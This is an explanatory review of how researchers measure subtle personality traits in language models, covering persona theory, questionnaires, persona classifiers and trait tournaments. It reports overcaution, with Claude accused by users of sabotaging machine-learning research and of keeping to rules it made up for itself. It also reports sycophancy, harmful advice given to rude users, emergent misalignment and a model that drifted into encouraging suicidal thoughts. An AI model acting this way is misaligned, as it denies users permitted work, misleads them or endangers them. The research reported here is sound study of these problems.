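# Evaluating subtle personality traits in language models

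## Traits, personas and the ways they are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is one set up to answer users. Chatbots differ in manner as well as in skill. One opens with praise, another asks what the user meant before it answers, and a third gives up a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Researchers have borrowed the word *trait* from psychology to describe a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Calling a model "curious" means only that its text contains questions and follow-ups more often than another model's. A model's *persona* is the character it presents, made up of all its traits.

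Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count a tendency as a trait only if it persists when the questions, the framing or the task change. A model that always picks the gamble labelled "B", whatever the odds, is consistent, but it is responding to the label rather than showing a taste for risk. Researchers still dispute whether today's models have any traits by this standard.

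### Where a persona comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, web pages, code and conversation. Predicting an argument on a forum or a scene in a novel requires some model of the people in it, so the network learns to continue text in the voices of many characters. In *post-training*, they adjust the network using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant replies the way the developers want.

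Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the second stage of training selects and refines one character from the repertoire learned in pretraining, and that the Assistant's behaviour then follows largely from that character's traits. If so, training on an example should push the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small, narrow set of examples) to answer simple coding requests with insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people. The broad change did not follow when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, since someone who writes bad code on request is merely obliging.

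Evidence from inside the networks is also consistent with this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models (the numbers a network computes to produce each word) while the models played 275 roles, from *bard* to *consultant*. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. For one model, they could run the same analysis on the version before post-training, and the roles differed along nearly identical dimensions.

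Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a later experiment as a possible conflict with it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human beings, including 100 in which a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In ordinary chats on other subjects, the model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. The account implies that a character who writes a story on request has shown only that it writes stories, so the model should not have picked up the adviser's behavior.

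Some developers add *character training* to steer a model towards a chosen persona. According to *Character training*, in the newsletter Interconnects, this training targets the manner of a response rather than its content. The article quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on the method. The developers write down a trait, the model generates questions users might ask that are relevant to it, and the model then answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they express the trait. Developers can also start shaping the persona during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model trained towards a desired persona from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values when pretraining ended, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training.

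The last influence is the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's first message. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks the means of control by their effect: a prompt works surprisingly well but is not stable, altering the activations while the model runs has more effect, and training has the most. Lu and colleagues conclude that even training ties a model only loosely to its default persona. Developers also publish documents describing the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which evaluators can use to decide what to look for. Lambert points out that a spec is only as useful as the effort put into making the model follow it.

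### What makes a trait subtle

A *subtle* trait shows rarely, weakly or only across several turns, so that a single answer seldom reveals it.

In the simplest case, a trait is subtle because it appears rarely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. One goblin in one answer is harmless, but use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, which makes the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. A training reward meant for that personality had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to conversations that didn't use it. Someone who reads only a handful of answers is unlikely to notice such a habit. If a tendency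 shows in one answer in fifty (an illustrative figure), a batch of twenty answers will contain no examples of it about two times in three.

Other tendencies are common but faint. In *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*, TechRadar asked ChatGPT "How are you?" in its Chat and Work modes. In Work mode, it replied that it was doing well and that it was good to hear from the user. The Chat reply included an emoji, a small joke about the week's AI news and a question back. Both replies were polite, and a dozen words accounted for the difference in warmth.

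An average can also hide a trait that depends on the situation. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Outside relationships the rate works out at about 7%, so a test built from questions about careers and money would have made the model look much more consistent than it was.

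Finally, some traits appear only after several turns. In the same data, sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. Single-question tests miss this effect because they give the user no chance to push back. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, against an average of 15% elsewhere), but this explains little of the difference in sycophancy between subjects. If the two rates held for every subject, the extra pushback would add about half a percentage point. A trait may also change gradually during a conversation, which is known as *drift*. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B talk at length with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the user, in this case one in emotional distress. Llama moved away from its Assistant persona over the conversation and eventually encouraged suicidal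 thoughts.

Digressiveness, a trait invented here to represent subtle traits in general, is the tendency to introduce a subject the user did not raise before finishing the one they did. For example, a digressive model might start explaining the history of tenancy law halfway through helping someone word a complaint to a landlord. A reader could mistake any one such reply for generosity.

### Why small tendencies matter

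Users notice changes in a model's manner, including changes that no published test describes. In February 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that an update of GPT-4o was the biggest change in feel he had noticed between intermediate versions of a model, and that it was almost entirely undocumented. He recounts that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August, users protested so strongly that the company restored it to paying users within about 24 hours.

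It is easier to notice a tendency in a model than to name it. In November 2026, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research, and Anthropic answered that the model was only overcautious. Pearl (2026) covers the dispute in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that a company spokesman described a model that sticks rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. In the same article, Drew Breunig, the founder of a software firm, objects to asking the model about its behaviour, because after a session that went badly it nearly always apologises, even when its decision was right.

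Small tendencies can also do harm. Tom's Guide reports in *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* that a Stanford study in *Science* found 11 models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more certain that they had been right. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which The Decoder covers in *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, found rare exchanges that undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated the exchanges well. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the trait. A low rate can still mean many cases, since 9% of Anthropic's guidance sample is about 3,400 conversations.

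### What each kind of measure observes

The sabotage dispute was about whether a model's behavior supported the conclusions people drew from it. Every measure of a trait also relies on an inference like this, though at different steps. In the table, an *LLM judge* is a language model that labels or scores another model's responses.

| Measure | What the tester observes | What the tester infers |
|---|---|---|
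| Questionnaire | The number a model picks on a rating scale for statements about itself | That this self-report matches its behaviour elsewhere |
| Choice between traits | Which of two traits a response expresses when the model may pick either | An order of preference among traits |
| Persona classifier | The persona label that a trained classifier gives to a response | That the response carries that character |
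| Rated free responses | Scores from people or an LLM judge on answers to open prompts | How often or how strongly the trait shows in such situations |
| Long conversation | The model's turns in order, often with a simulated user | How the trait depends on earlier turns, and whether it drifts |
| Reading of internal activations | Numbers inside the network, measured along a direction that researchers link to a trait | That the direction tracks the trait and that behaviour follows |

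Open Character Training, a public replication of the laboratories' methods, used both the choice between traits and the persona classifier. Making a model choose can reveal a preference that doesn't show in the content of its answers. In its second experiment, *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned a model on stories about a character who gave good advice on spreadsheets but whose body language suggested a dislike of them. The model then picked spreadsheet tasks less often when it had to choose between two tasks. Researchers can also measure a persona from a model's activations at every turn, but activations reflect much else besides persona. The persona dimensions that Lu and colleagues found accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects the responses' subject matter and sentence structure.

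The questionnaires come mostly from human psychology, where the usual scheme is the *Big Five*: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these dimensions from which descriptions of people tend to go together. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, an inventory of 300 statements. Some statements are forward-keyed, so that agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), and others are reverse-keyed, so that agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool"). The five dimensions are broad by design, and digressiveness is not one of them.

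Two standards apply to all six kinds of measure. *Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is how far it captures the trait it is named after. Suppose a tidiness questionnaire has ten statements, each answered from 1 to 5. Six are forward-keyed and four are reverse-keyed, and for those four the tester flips the scale, so that a 4 counts as a 2. If a model answers 4 to every statement on every run, its score is always (6 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 3.2, which is perfectly reliable. Yet the model has agreed both that it keeps things tidy and that it leaves a mess. It would score 4.0 if all ten statements were forward-keyed and 2.0 if all were reverse-keyed, so its score reflects the mix of statements and has no validity as a measure of tidiness. In practice, five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item.

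Measurements can also be invalid in free conversation. When *Story Imprinting* repeated the insult experiment with another model, Kimi-K2.6, even the version without fine-tuning gave harmful advice to rude users at a rate clearly above zero. A reading of some of the transcripts suggested that the model had taken the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed the advice to suit the user. A judge that counts harmful advice after insults would score this the same as retaliation, although the trait behind it is sycophancy.

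## What personality questionnaires detect and miss

Most published personality scores for language models come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons* that people now use these scores to compare systems and to support claims about governance. A questionnaire takes minutes to run and needs no judge, so it is the obvious first test for a model that seems too yielding or too talkative. The result is a self-report, which is useful only as far as it matches how the model behaves in conversations about other things.

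### How testers give and score a questionnaire

The usual short instrument is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) applied to early models in *AI Psychometrics*. It has 44 statements covering five dimensions, each rated on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". In the simplest procedure, the tester sends the model one statement and tells it to reply with only a number. To score a dimension, the tester flips the reverse-keyed answers, as in the tidiness example, and averages them with the rest. Each average covers about nine answers.

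Models choose their words partly at random, so the same statement may get a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Some testers repeat every statement and average the answers. Others read off the probability that the network gives to each number and compute the expected answer. For example, if a model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the expected answer is 3.9. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried both methods on seven models. The results correlated at .999, so the choice between the methods hardly matters. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a high score on one measure goes with neither high nor low scores on the other.)

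The model's answers depend more on what else is in the conversation. Contreras opened a new conversation for every statement. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, normally went through the statements in a single conversation, with the earlier answers still in the text. Some early testers pasted in the whole questionnaire at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the one before.

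### The best case for questionnaires

In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested the validity of the method. They gave 18 models both the BFI and a 300-statement inventory, with the same set of contextual prompts for each. If the two inventories measure the same thing, extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and less strongly with the other four traits. Large models trained to follow instructions passed this test. Contreras, reviewing the work, puts the agreement at about .80 to .90 for the largest of them. Smaller models, and models without post-training, gave inconsistent answers. The researchers could also move each trait through nine levels by changing the prompt, and the change carried over into social media posts that the models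 wrote.

This is good evidence that a capable model can keep to a character across several tasks. An earlier version of the work, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), likewise framed the question as whether models *simulate* human traits reliably. But much of the variation came from the prompts. A model instructed to be very outgoing will rate itself as outgoing on both inventories and then write exuberant posts. It doesn't follow that two models without such instructions differ in sociability as much as their scores do. Serapio-García himself warns in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that a chatbot may describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a task with the same prompts.

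In a November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz compared seven models with 70 people. Both groups filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). They also wrote short descriptions of themselves in German, answering prompts such as "What are your hopes for the future?" Ten people and six models then rated the writers' personalities. The questionnaires did well on reliability. When the researchers repeated the Big Five test a day later, the scores correlated at .88, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية*. Psychologists find similar correlations in people.

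The figure means less for a model than it would for a person. Retesting a person the next day checks whether their answers outlast a mood, but a model's network is normally the same on both days, so a high correlation shows mainly that its answers are not random. The free texts don't settle the matter either, because they are also self-descriptions. A model may agree with "I am thorough" and then write a paragraph about how thorough it is. However, Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the models differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the personalities that raters found in their texts, so some of the difference between models may come from the questionnaire format.

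### How a small tendency gets lost

Respondents of all kinds have habits that distort questionnaires, and these do the most damage when the trait of interest is narrow.

*Agreement bias* is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, as with the models that agree both that they are tidy and that they are messy. Dorner and colleagues, cited by Contreras, tested three models and found a bias of up to 1.5 points on the five-point scale. If a dimension has as many reverse-keyed statements as forward-keyed ones, a uniform bias cancels out in the average. The bias seldom cancels out for a narrow tendency, because an inventory may contain only one statement about it. If that statement is forward-keyed and the model adds half a point to every answer, the tendency looks half a point stronger than it is.

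*Social desirability bias* is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports it in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2, with newer and larger models more inclined to it. As a model worked through more statements, its answers shifted further towards the desirable end, by up to 1.2 standard deviations in Contreras's summary. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a value from the average.) The statements apparently give the model enough context to treat the exchange as a personality test. In the Mainz study, too, the models came out as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people. Their prose gave readers the same impression. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*, emotional stability was the trait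 on which people rated the chatbots' texts most favourably compared with their own.

When all models lean towards the same flattering profile, little room remains for the differences between them. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports BFI scores from 20 repeated measurements of three OpenAI models:

| Dimension | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
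|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost the same on agreeableness and extraversion, the traits where one might expect to find the warmth that users missed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The only large difference is in conscientiousness, where GPT-5 scores higher. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they may not have tested quite the same model that users met. Still, a tester with only these scores would not have predicted the users' protests.

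Answers also depend on the order and wording of the statements. Tosato and colleagues tested 25 open models with a framework they call PERSIST, collecting more than two million responses. For most of the experiments they switched off the random choice of words, so that any change in an answer had to come from a change in the input. They put the statements in 250 different orders and reworded each one in 100 ways that kept its meaning. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), answers to the same statement had a standard deviation above 0.3. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers less consistent, because it produced different justifications on different runs and reached different conclusions. Replacing statements about human life with ones that suit a chatbot, such as "Focuses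 on negative aspects" for "Is depressed, blue," didn't help either.

For a broad dimension, some of this noise averages out. If nine statements each vary independently by 0.3, their mean varies by 0.3/√9 = 0.1. But a new order may shift several answers in the same direction, in which case less of the noise cancels. This averaging doesn't help when a tendency is measured by only one statement.

Averaging also dilutes any change specific to one statement. Suppose an update makes a model give way to users more easily, and its answer to just one of the nine agreeableness statements shifts by a full point. The agreeableness score then moves by 1/9, or 0.11. On the 300-statement inventory, with 60 statements to a dimension, it moves by less than 0.02. In *Effects of personality steering*, GPT-4o's agreeableness score varied between repeated measurements with a standard deviation of 0.32. If a tester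 measured the old and new versions 20 times each, chance alone would typically separate the two averages by about 0.10, so a real shift of 0.11 would be very hard to recognise. With hundreds of repetitions the tester could detect the shift, but would learn only that "agreeableness" had gone up slightly.

These inventories leave out many subtle traits. The BFI statements closest to digressiveness are about being talkative and being easily distracted. The first counts towards extraversion and the second against conscientiousness, so a digressive model might score slightly higher on extraversion and slightly lower on conscientiousness, as would a chatty, careless model. Other statements describe things a chatbot doesn't do. Agreeing with "Love surprise parties" raises the extraversion score on the 300-statement inventory, but a model can only answer on behalf of someone who could attend one.

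### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

A questionnaire with all these faults might still be worth using if its scores predicted behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-trained models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and then had them do tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
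- For social bias, it matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice, once with the answer and once on review. This gave two measures, how well the confidence fitted the accuracy and how far the two statements agreed.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a contrary opinion from the user.

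Research on people suggests whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In language models, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

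The researchers also gave the models personas. Models prompted with an agreeable persona rated themselves much more agreeable (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but they gave way to the user hardly any more than before (0.03, well within chance). But Serapio-García and colleagues had found that prompted traits did carry over into the social media posts that models wrote. The two results are compatible if a persona prompt changes a model's tone more readily than its decisions, since a post is nearly all tone, while a dilemma requires the model to decide whether to change its answer.

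We should be cautious about this failure for two reasons. First, Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, across 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (the setting for randomness) and repeated run. A single model's character may vary very little across these combinations, and a trait that doesn't vary can't correlate with behaviour. Second, the models may have had self-knowledge that the Big Five traits were too coarse to express. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20.

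Contreras's study avoids both problems, because it compares models with one another and uses statements written for them. He listed tendencies that researchers had already documented in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. From these he wrote 240 statements to rate and 60 short scenarios with four options each, and he gave every one of them to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together, produced five traits:

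- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- *Guardedness*: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness*: original, confident and opinionated answers.
- *Verbosity*: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

This questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to one trait's statements are and has a maximum of 1, was at least .93 for every trait. Contreras also found the same five groups after splitting the data in half.

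To compare self-reports with behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user prompts that gave the models a chance to show the traits without requiring them to, and collected five answers per prompt from each model. People rated 300 of the resulting 2,500 answers on the same five traits. Across the 25 models, self-reports correlated with these ratings at .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18), which means they accounted for less than 1% of the variation between models in rated behaviour.

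Noise in the ratings limits how strongly any questionnaire can correlate with them. As a rule of thumb, the maximum is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, at .62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about .78. The actual correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. LLM judges broadly agreed with the people about how guarded the models were, which suggests that the differences were observable. Contreras suggests that training attaches more value to caution than to length, and that models therefore describe themselves as careful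 regardless of how careful they are.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reports correlated with the ratings at .40, and the highest correlation possible given the noise was about .56. This is encouraging but far from settled, because the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-keyed statements, so a general tendency to agree could have raised some models' scores.

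Deference is the trait closest to digressiveness, since it includes staying within the scope of the request. Its correlation was −.10, but the ratings were least reliable for this trait and the interval is wide (−.54 to .23), so the result is weak evidence either way. The prompts were also poorly suited to traits that take several turns to appear. A model that gives way only after its user has objected twice would not have had the chance to show it.

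The scenarios give a second reason for doubt, one that doesn't depend on raters. Contreras wrote them to cover the same tendencies as the statements, but had the models choose what they would do instead of rating themselves. If the models had settled views of themselves, the two formats should have put them in roughly the same order. The average correlation between the two orders was −.07. Contreras allows that questionnaires may bring out a special survey-taking persona, which would mean the gap is partly due to the difference in format, but the problem is the same for a tester who wants to know how a model treats its users.

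### Questions about one specific behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) partly defends self-reports. It argues that earlier tests, including those in the same team's *The Personality Illusion*, asked about the wrong thing. It uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict what people will do. In this theory, behaviour follows from intention, which depends on a person's attitude to the act, what they believe others expect, and how much control they think they have over the act.

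Statements based on this theory specify the target, action, context and time of the behaviour. For the card task, a general BFI statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" becomes "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about .47, more than twice as strongly as broad traits do.

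Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models, each in 54 conditions, and followed them with the tasks on risk, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. At first, the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, but the instructions did not tell the model to act consistently with its answers. On the risk, sycophancy and honesty tasks, answers to the specific statements predicted behaviour with a mean r of .40, as well as they do in people. The Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations with broad traits, three were significant, while about four would be expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

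The researchers then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour with both in the same conversation and in separate ones. The last column shows how similar the behaviour was, condition by condition, with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
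|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared because the behaviour changed between the two arrangements. The self-reports stayed fairly consistent (r = .59).

*Context priming* explains how a model's questionnaire answers can match its later behaviour in the same conversation without reflecting a stable trait. After a questionnaire, the text that the model continues includes the statements and its own answers. A model with no settled tendency to hold its ground might answer 5 to "I intend to keep my view if the user disagrees" in one conversation and 2 in another (the figures are illustrative). When the user later disagrees, the model is more likely to hold firm in the first conversation and yield in the second,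 because those replies fit its earlier answers. Over 54 such conversations, the answers and the behaviour will correlate, but neither is evidence of what the model does with a user who never raised the subject.

The statements can have the same effect even without the answers. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tend to adopt it. The question then works as a weak instruction that moves the self-report and the behaviour together. In Qwen 235B, the questionnaire changed the sycophancy it was meant to predict. Sycophancy with the questionnaire in the conversation correlated at −.96 with sycophancy without it, so the conditions in which the model gave way most after the questionnaire were the ones in which it otherwise gave way least.

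The link for honesty mostly survived, which is the study's best evidence that a self-report can reflect something lasting. The task may partly explain why, since the model shows its "honesty" by rating its own confidence. That rating is itself a kind of self-report, much closer to a questionnaire than an argument with a user is.

On the implicit bias task, models that stated a stronger intention to sort people without bias made *more* stereotyped associations, whether the intention and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues exclude this task from the mean of .40 because the theory covers deliberate acts, and because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. Including it lowers the mean to .25. The exclusion is reasonable for testing the theory, but someone who relied on the models' stated intentions would have picked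 the more biased behaviour wherever this pattern held.

The models also varied widely around these averages. In a single conversation, the overall correlation ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues tried to restore it in the others by giving each model 30 detailed personas, reasoning that a definite character would carry over between conversations. The personas made self-reports more stable in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine models. A developer who relies on questionnaires to check a custom persona could easily conclude that it had changed the model's behavior when it had changed only the self-description.

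### When a questionnaire is informative

A questionnaire score is evidence about a model's behaviour only if someone has shown that answers to the same statements in one conversation predict that behaviour in another. The evidence must also cover the kind of comparison the tester wants to make. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how one model varies between settings, so even their result for honesty doesn't show that a questionnaire can identify the more honest of two models. That requires comparing scores with behaviour across many models, as Contreras did. The direction of the link matters less than its stability. If stated fairness reliably went with biased behaviour across models, a tester who knew this could use the fairness scores to predict bias.

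Without such a test, the score measures how the model describes itself, which can still be worth knowing. Users ask chatbots what they are like, and a developer may want the answer to stay the same after an update or to fit the persona the company advertises. A tester can check this in minutes with a questionnaire, provided they vary the order and wording and report how much the answers change.

For digressiveness, a tester could ask several dozen models, each in a fresh conversation, to rate how well a statement such as "I bring up new subjects before I have finished with the user's own" describes them. The tester would then have to count how often each model does this in separate conversations where nobody has mentioned digressions. The ratings could replace the counts only if the two matched, and only for models similar to those tested.

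## What persona classifiers, trait rankings and release tests miss

A tester who distrusts a model's self-reports can score its ordinary answers instead. These scores can still be too coarse for a subtle trait, because someone has to choose the categories beforehand.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) devised two tests of this kind to check whether they had successfully trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 personas. Nine of the personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic and loving. The other two were "flourishing", a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first, and "misaligned", one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

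### Sorting answers into 11 personas

For the first test, every model answered the same 500 user prompts in every persona. Some versions were trained to have the persona, while others got it only from a system prompt or from changes to their activations. The researchers then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability that an answer came from each of the 11 personas. Because all the personas answered the same prompts, the classifier had to identify them by how they answered rather than by the topic.

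The models then answered the prompts again with an added instruction to drop the act. There were eight such instructions, including one to ignore any role-play and one to try very hard to be neutral. If the classifier still recognised the persona, the researchers took this as a sign that the persona went deeper than role-play. They reported the result as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For the sarcastic persona, for example, the score combines the share of answers labelled "sarcastic" that came from the sarcastic model with the share of that model's answers that got the label.

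In a variation, the original model gave the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. Llama scored 0.95 after the full training and 0.79 after only the first of its two stages. The plain first answer more often led the partly trained model to return to a plain manner.

The classifier suits this purpose well because the score falls when a sarcastic model reverts to ordinary helpfulness. But it has no label for an ordinary assistant, so it assigns ordinary answers to one of the 11 personas too. If two polite assistants differ only in that one sometimes asks what the user meant, both will probably get whichever label best fits polite prose. Sarcastic and loving answers differ in nearly every sentence, so telling them apart is little evidence that the classifier can distinguish assistants that differ in one sentence out of fifty.

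The probabilities also don't measure how strongly an answer expresses a trait. A probability of 0.9 for "loving" means the classifier puts a 90% chance on the "loving" model having written the answer. A mildly affectionate answer could get the same probability as a gushing one if it fits no other persona.

One published example comes close to digressiveness. When a user asked the impulsive Llama how familiar it was with differential geometry, it moved on to black holes and machine learning, then apologised for getting carried away. But the answer is also full of exclamation marks, and the classifier could have identified it as impulsive from those alone. If a model wandered through the same subjects in calm, orderly prose, the classifier might label it "mathematical".

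The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the three models because they had noticed that the same persona looked different in each. Scores from different classifiers don't share a scale, so they can't show which of two models is more sarcastic. In *Opening the black box of character training*, a post about work he co-wrote, Lambert (2025) concedes that the method "needs more investment".

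### Ranking traits by choice

The other test uses 144 traits, each a single word such as *pedantic* or *supportive*, and works like a tournament:

1. A system prompt offers the model two traits drawn at random. It tells the model to choose one, keep to it and not say which it chose.
2. The model answers a prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
3. An LLM judge, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the answer and decides which of the two traits it shows. That trait wins the round.
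4. After 25,000 rounds, the researchers turn the wins and losses into an Elo score for each trait.

Elo scores come from chess. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. In the usual form, a trait with score A beats a trait with score B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a 200-point lead gives the higher-scoring trait a 76% chance of winning.

The ranking can separate similar-sounding personas. Training Llama towards either "flourishing" or "loving" made it avoid arrogance, but "flourishing" moved it further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while "loving" made it gentler and more contemplative. The ranking also showed that, before any character training, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. The three models' rankings then had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44, where 1 means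 identical orderings. After all three had learned the loving persona, the average rose to 0.87.

But the ranking doesn't show how often a trait appears. Suppose one model digresses in one answer out of five and another in one out of fifty (illustrative figures), and a tester adds *digressive* to the list. Both models may pick nearly any other trait over it, so that it ranks near the bottom for both. The scores are also relative, so a trait can fall in the ranking because the model has come to favour others, even if it appears in ordinary conversation as often as before.

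The judge must also name one of the two traits even when the model ignores the choice and answers in its usual style. A numbered list of steps looks more *methodical* than *mystical*, whichever trait the model chose. The scores therefore mix preference with default style. Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three wordings, one of which told the model to choose at random. A trait that still wins under that wording probably reflects habit more than preference.

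The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the example answers from which the models learned their personas and judged which traits those models showed. If its examples portrayed gentleness oddly, the models will have learned that odd version and the judge will have recognised it as gentleness. Maiya and colleagues warn of bias and circularity and suggest checking the results with human raters and other judges.

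### Nine models with similar rankings

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, ran the tournament on nine models from different developers: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini. To save money, they mostly chose the smaller models in each family. Each model gave 10,256 answers, about one for every pair of the 144 traits. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge.

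The nine models ranked the traits similarly, with pairwise correlations from 0.636 to 0.906 and a mean of 0.763. Six models ranked *structured* first, and all nine ranked *foolish* and *sycophantic* among their bottom 15 traits.

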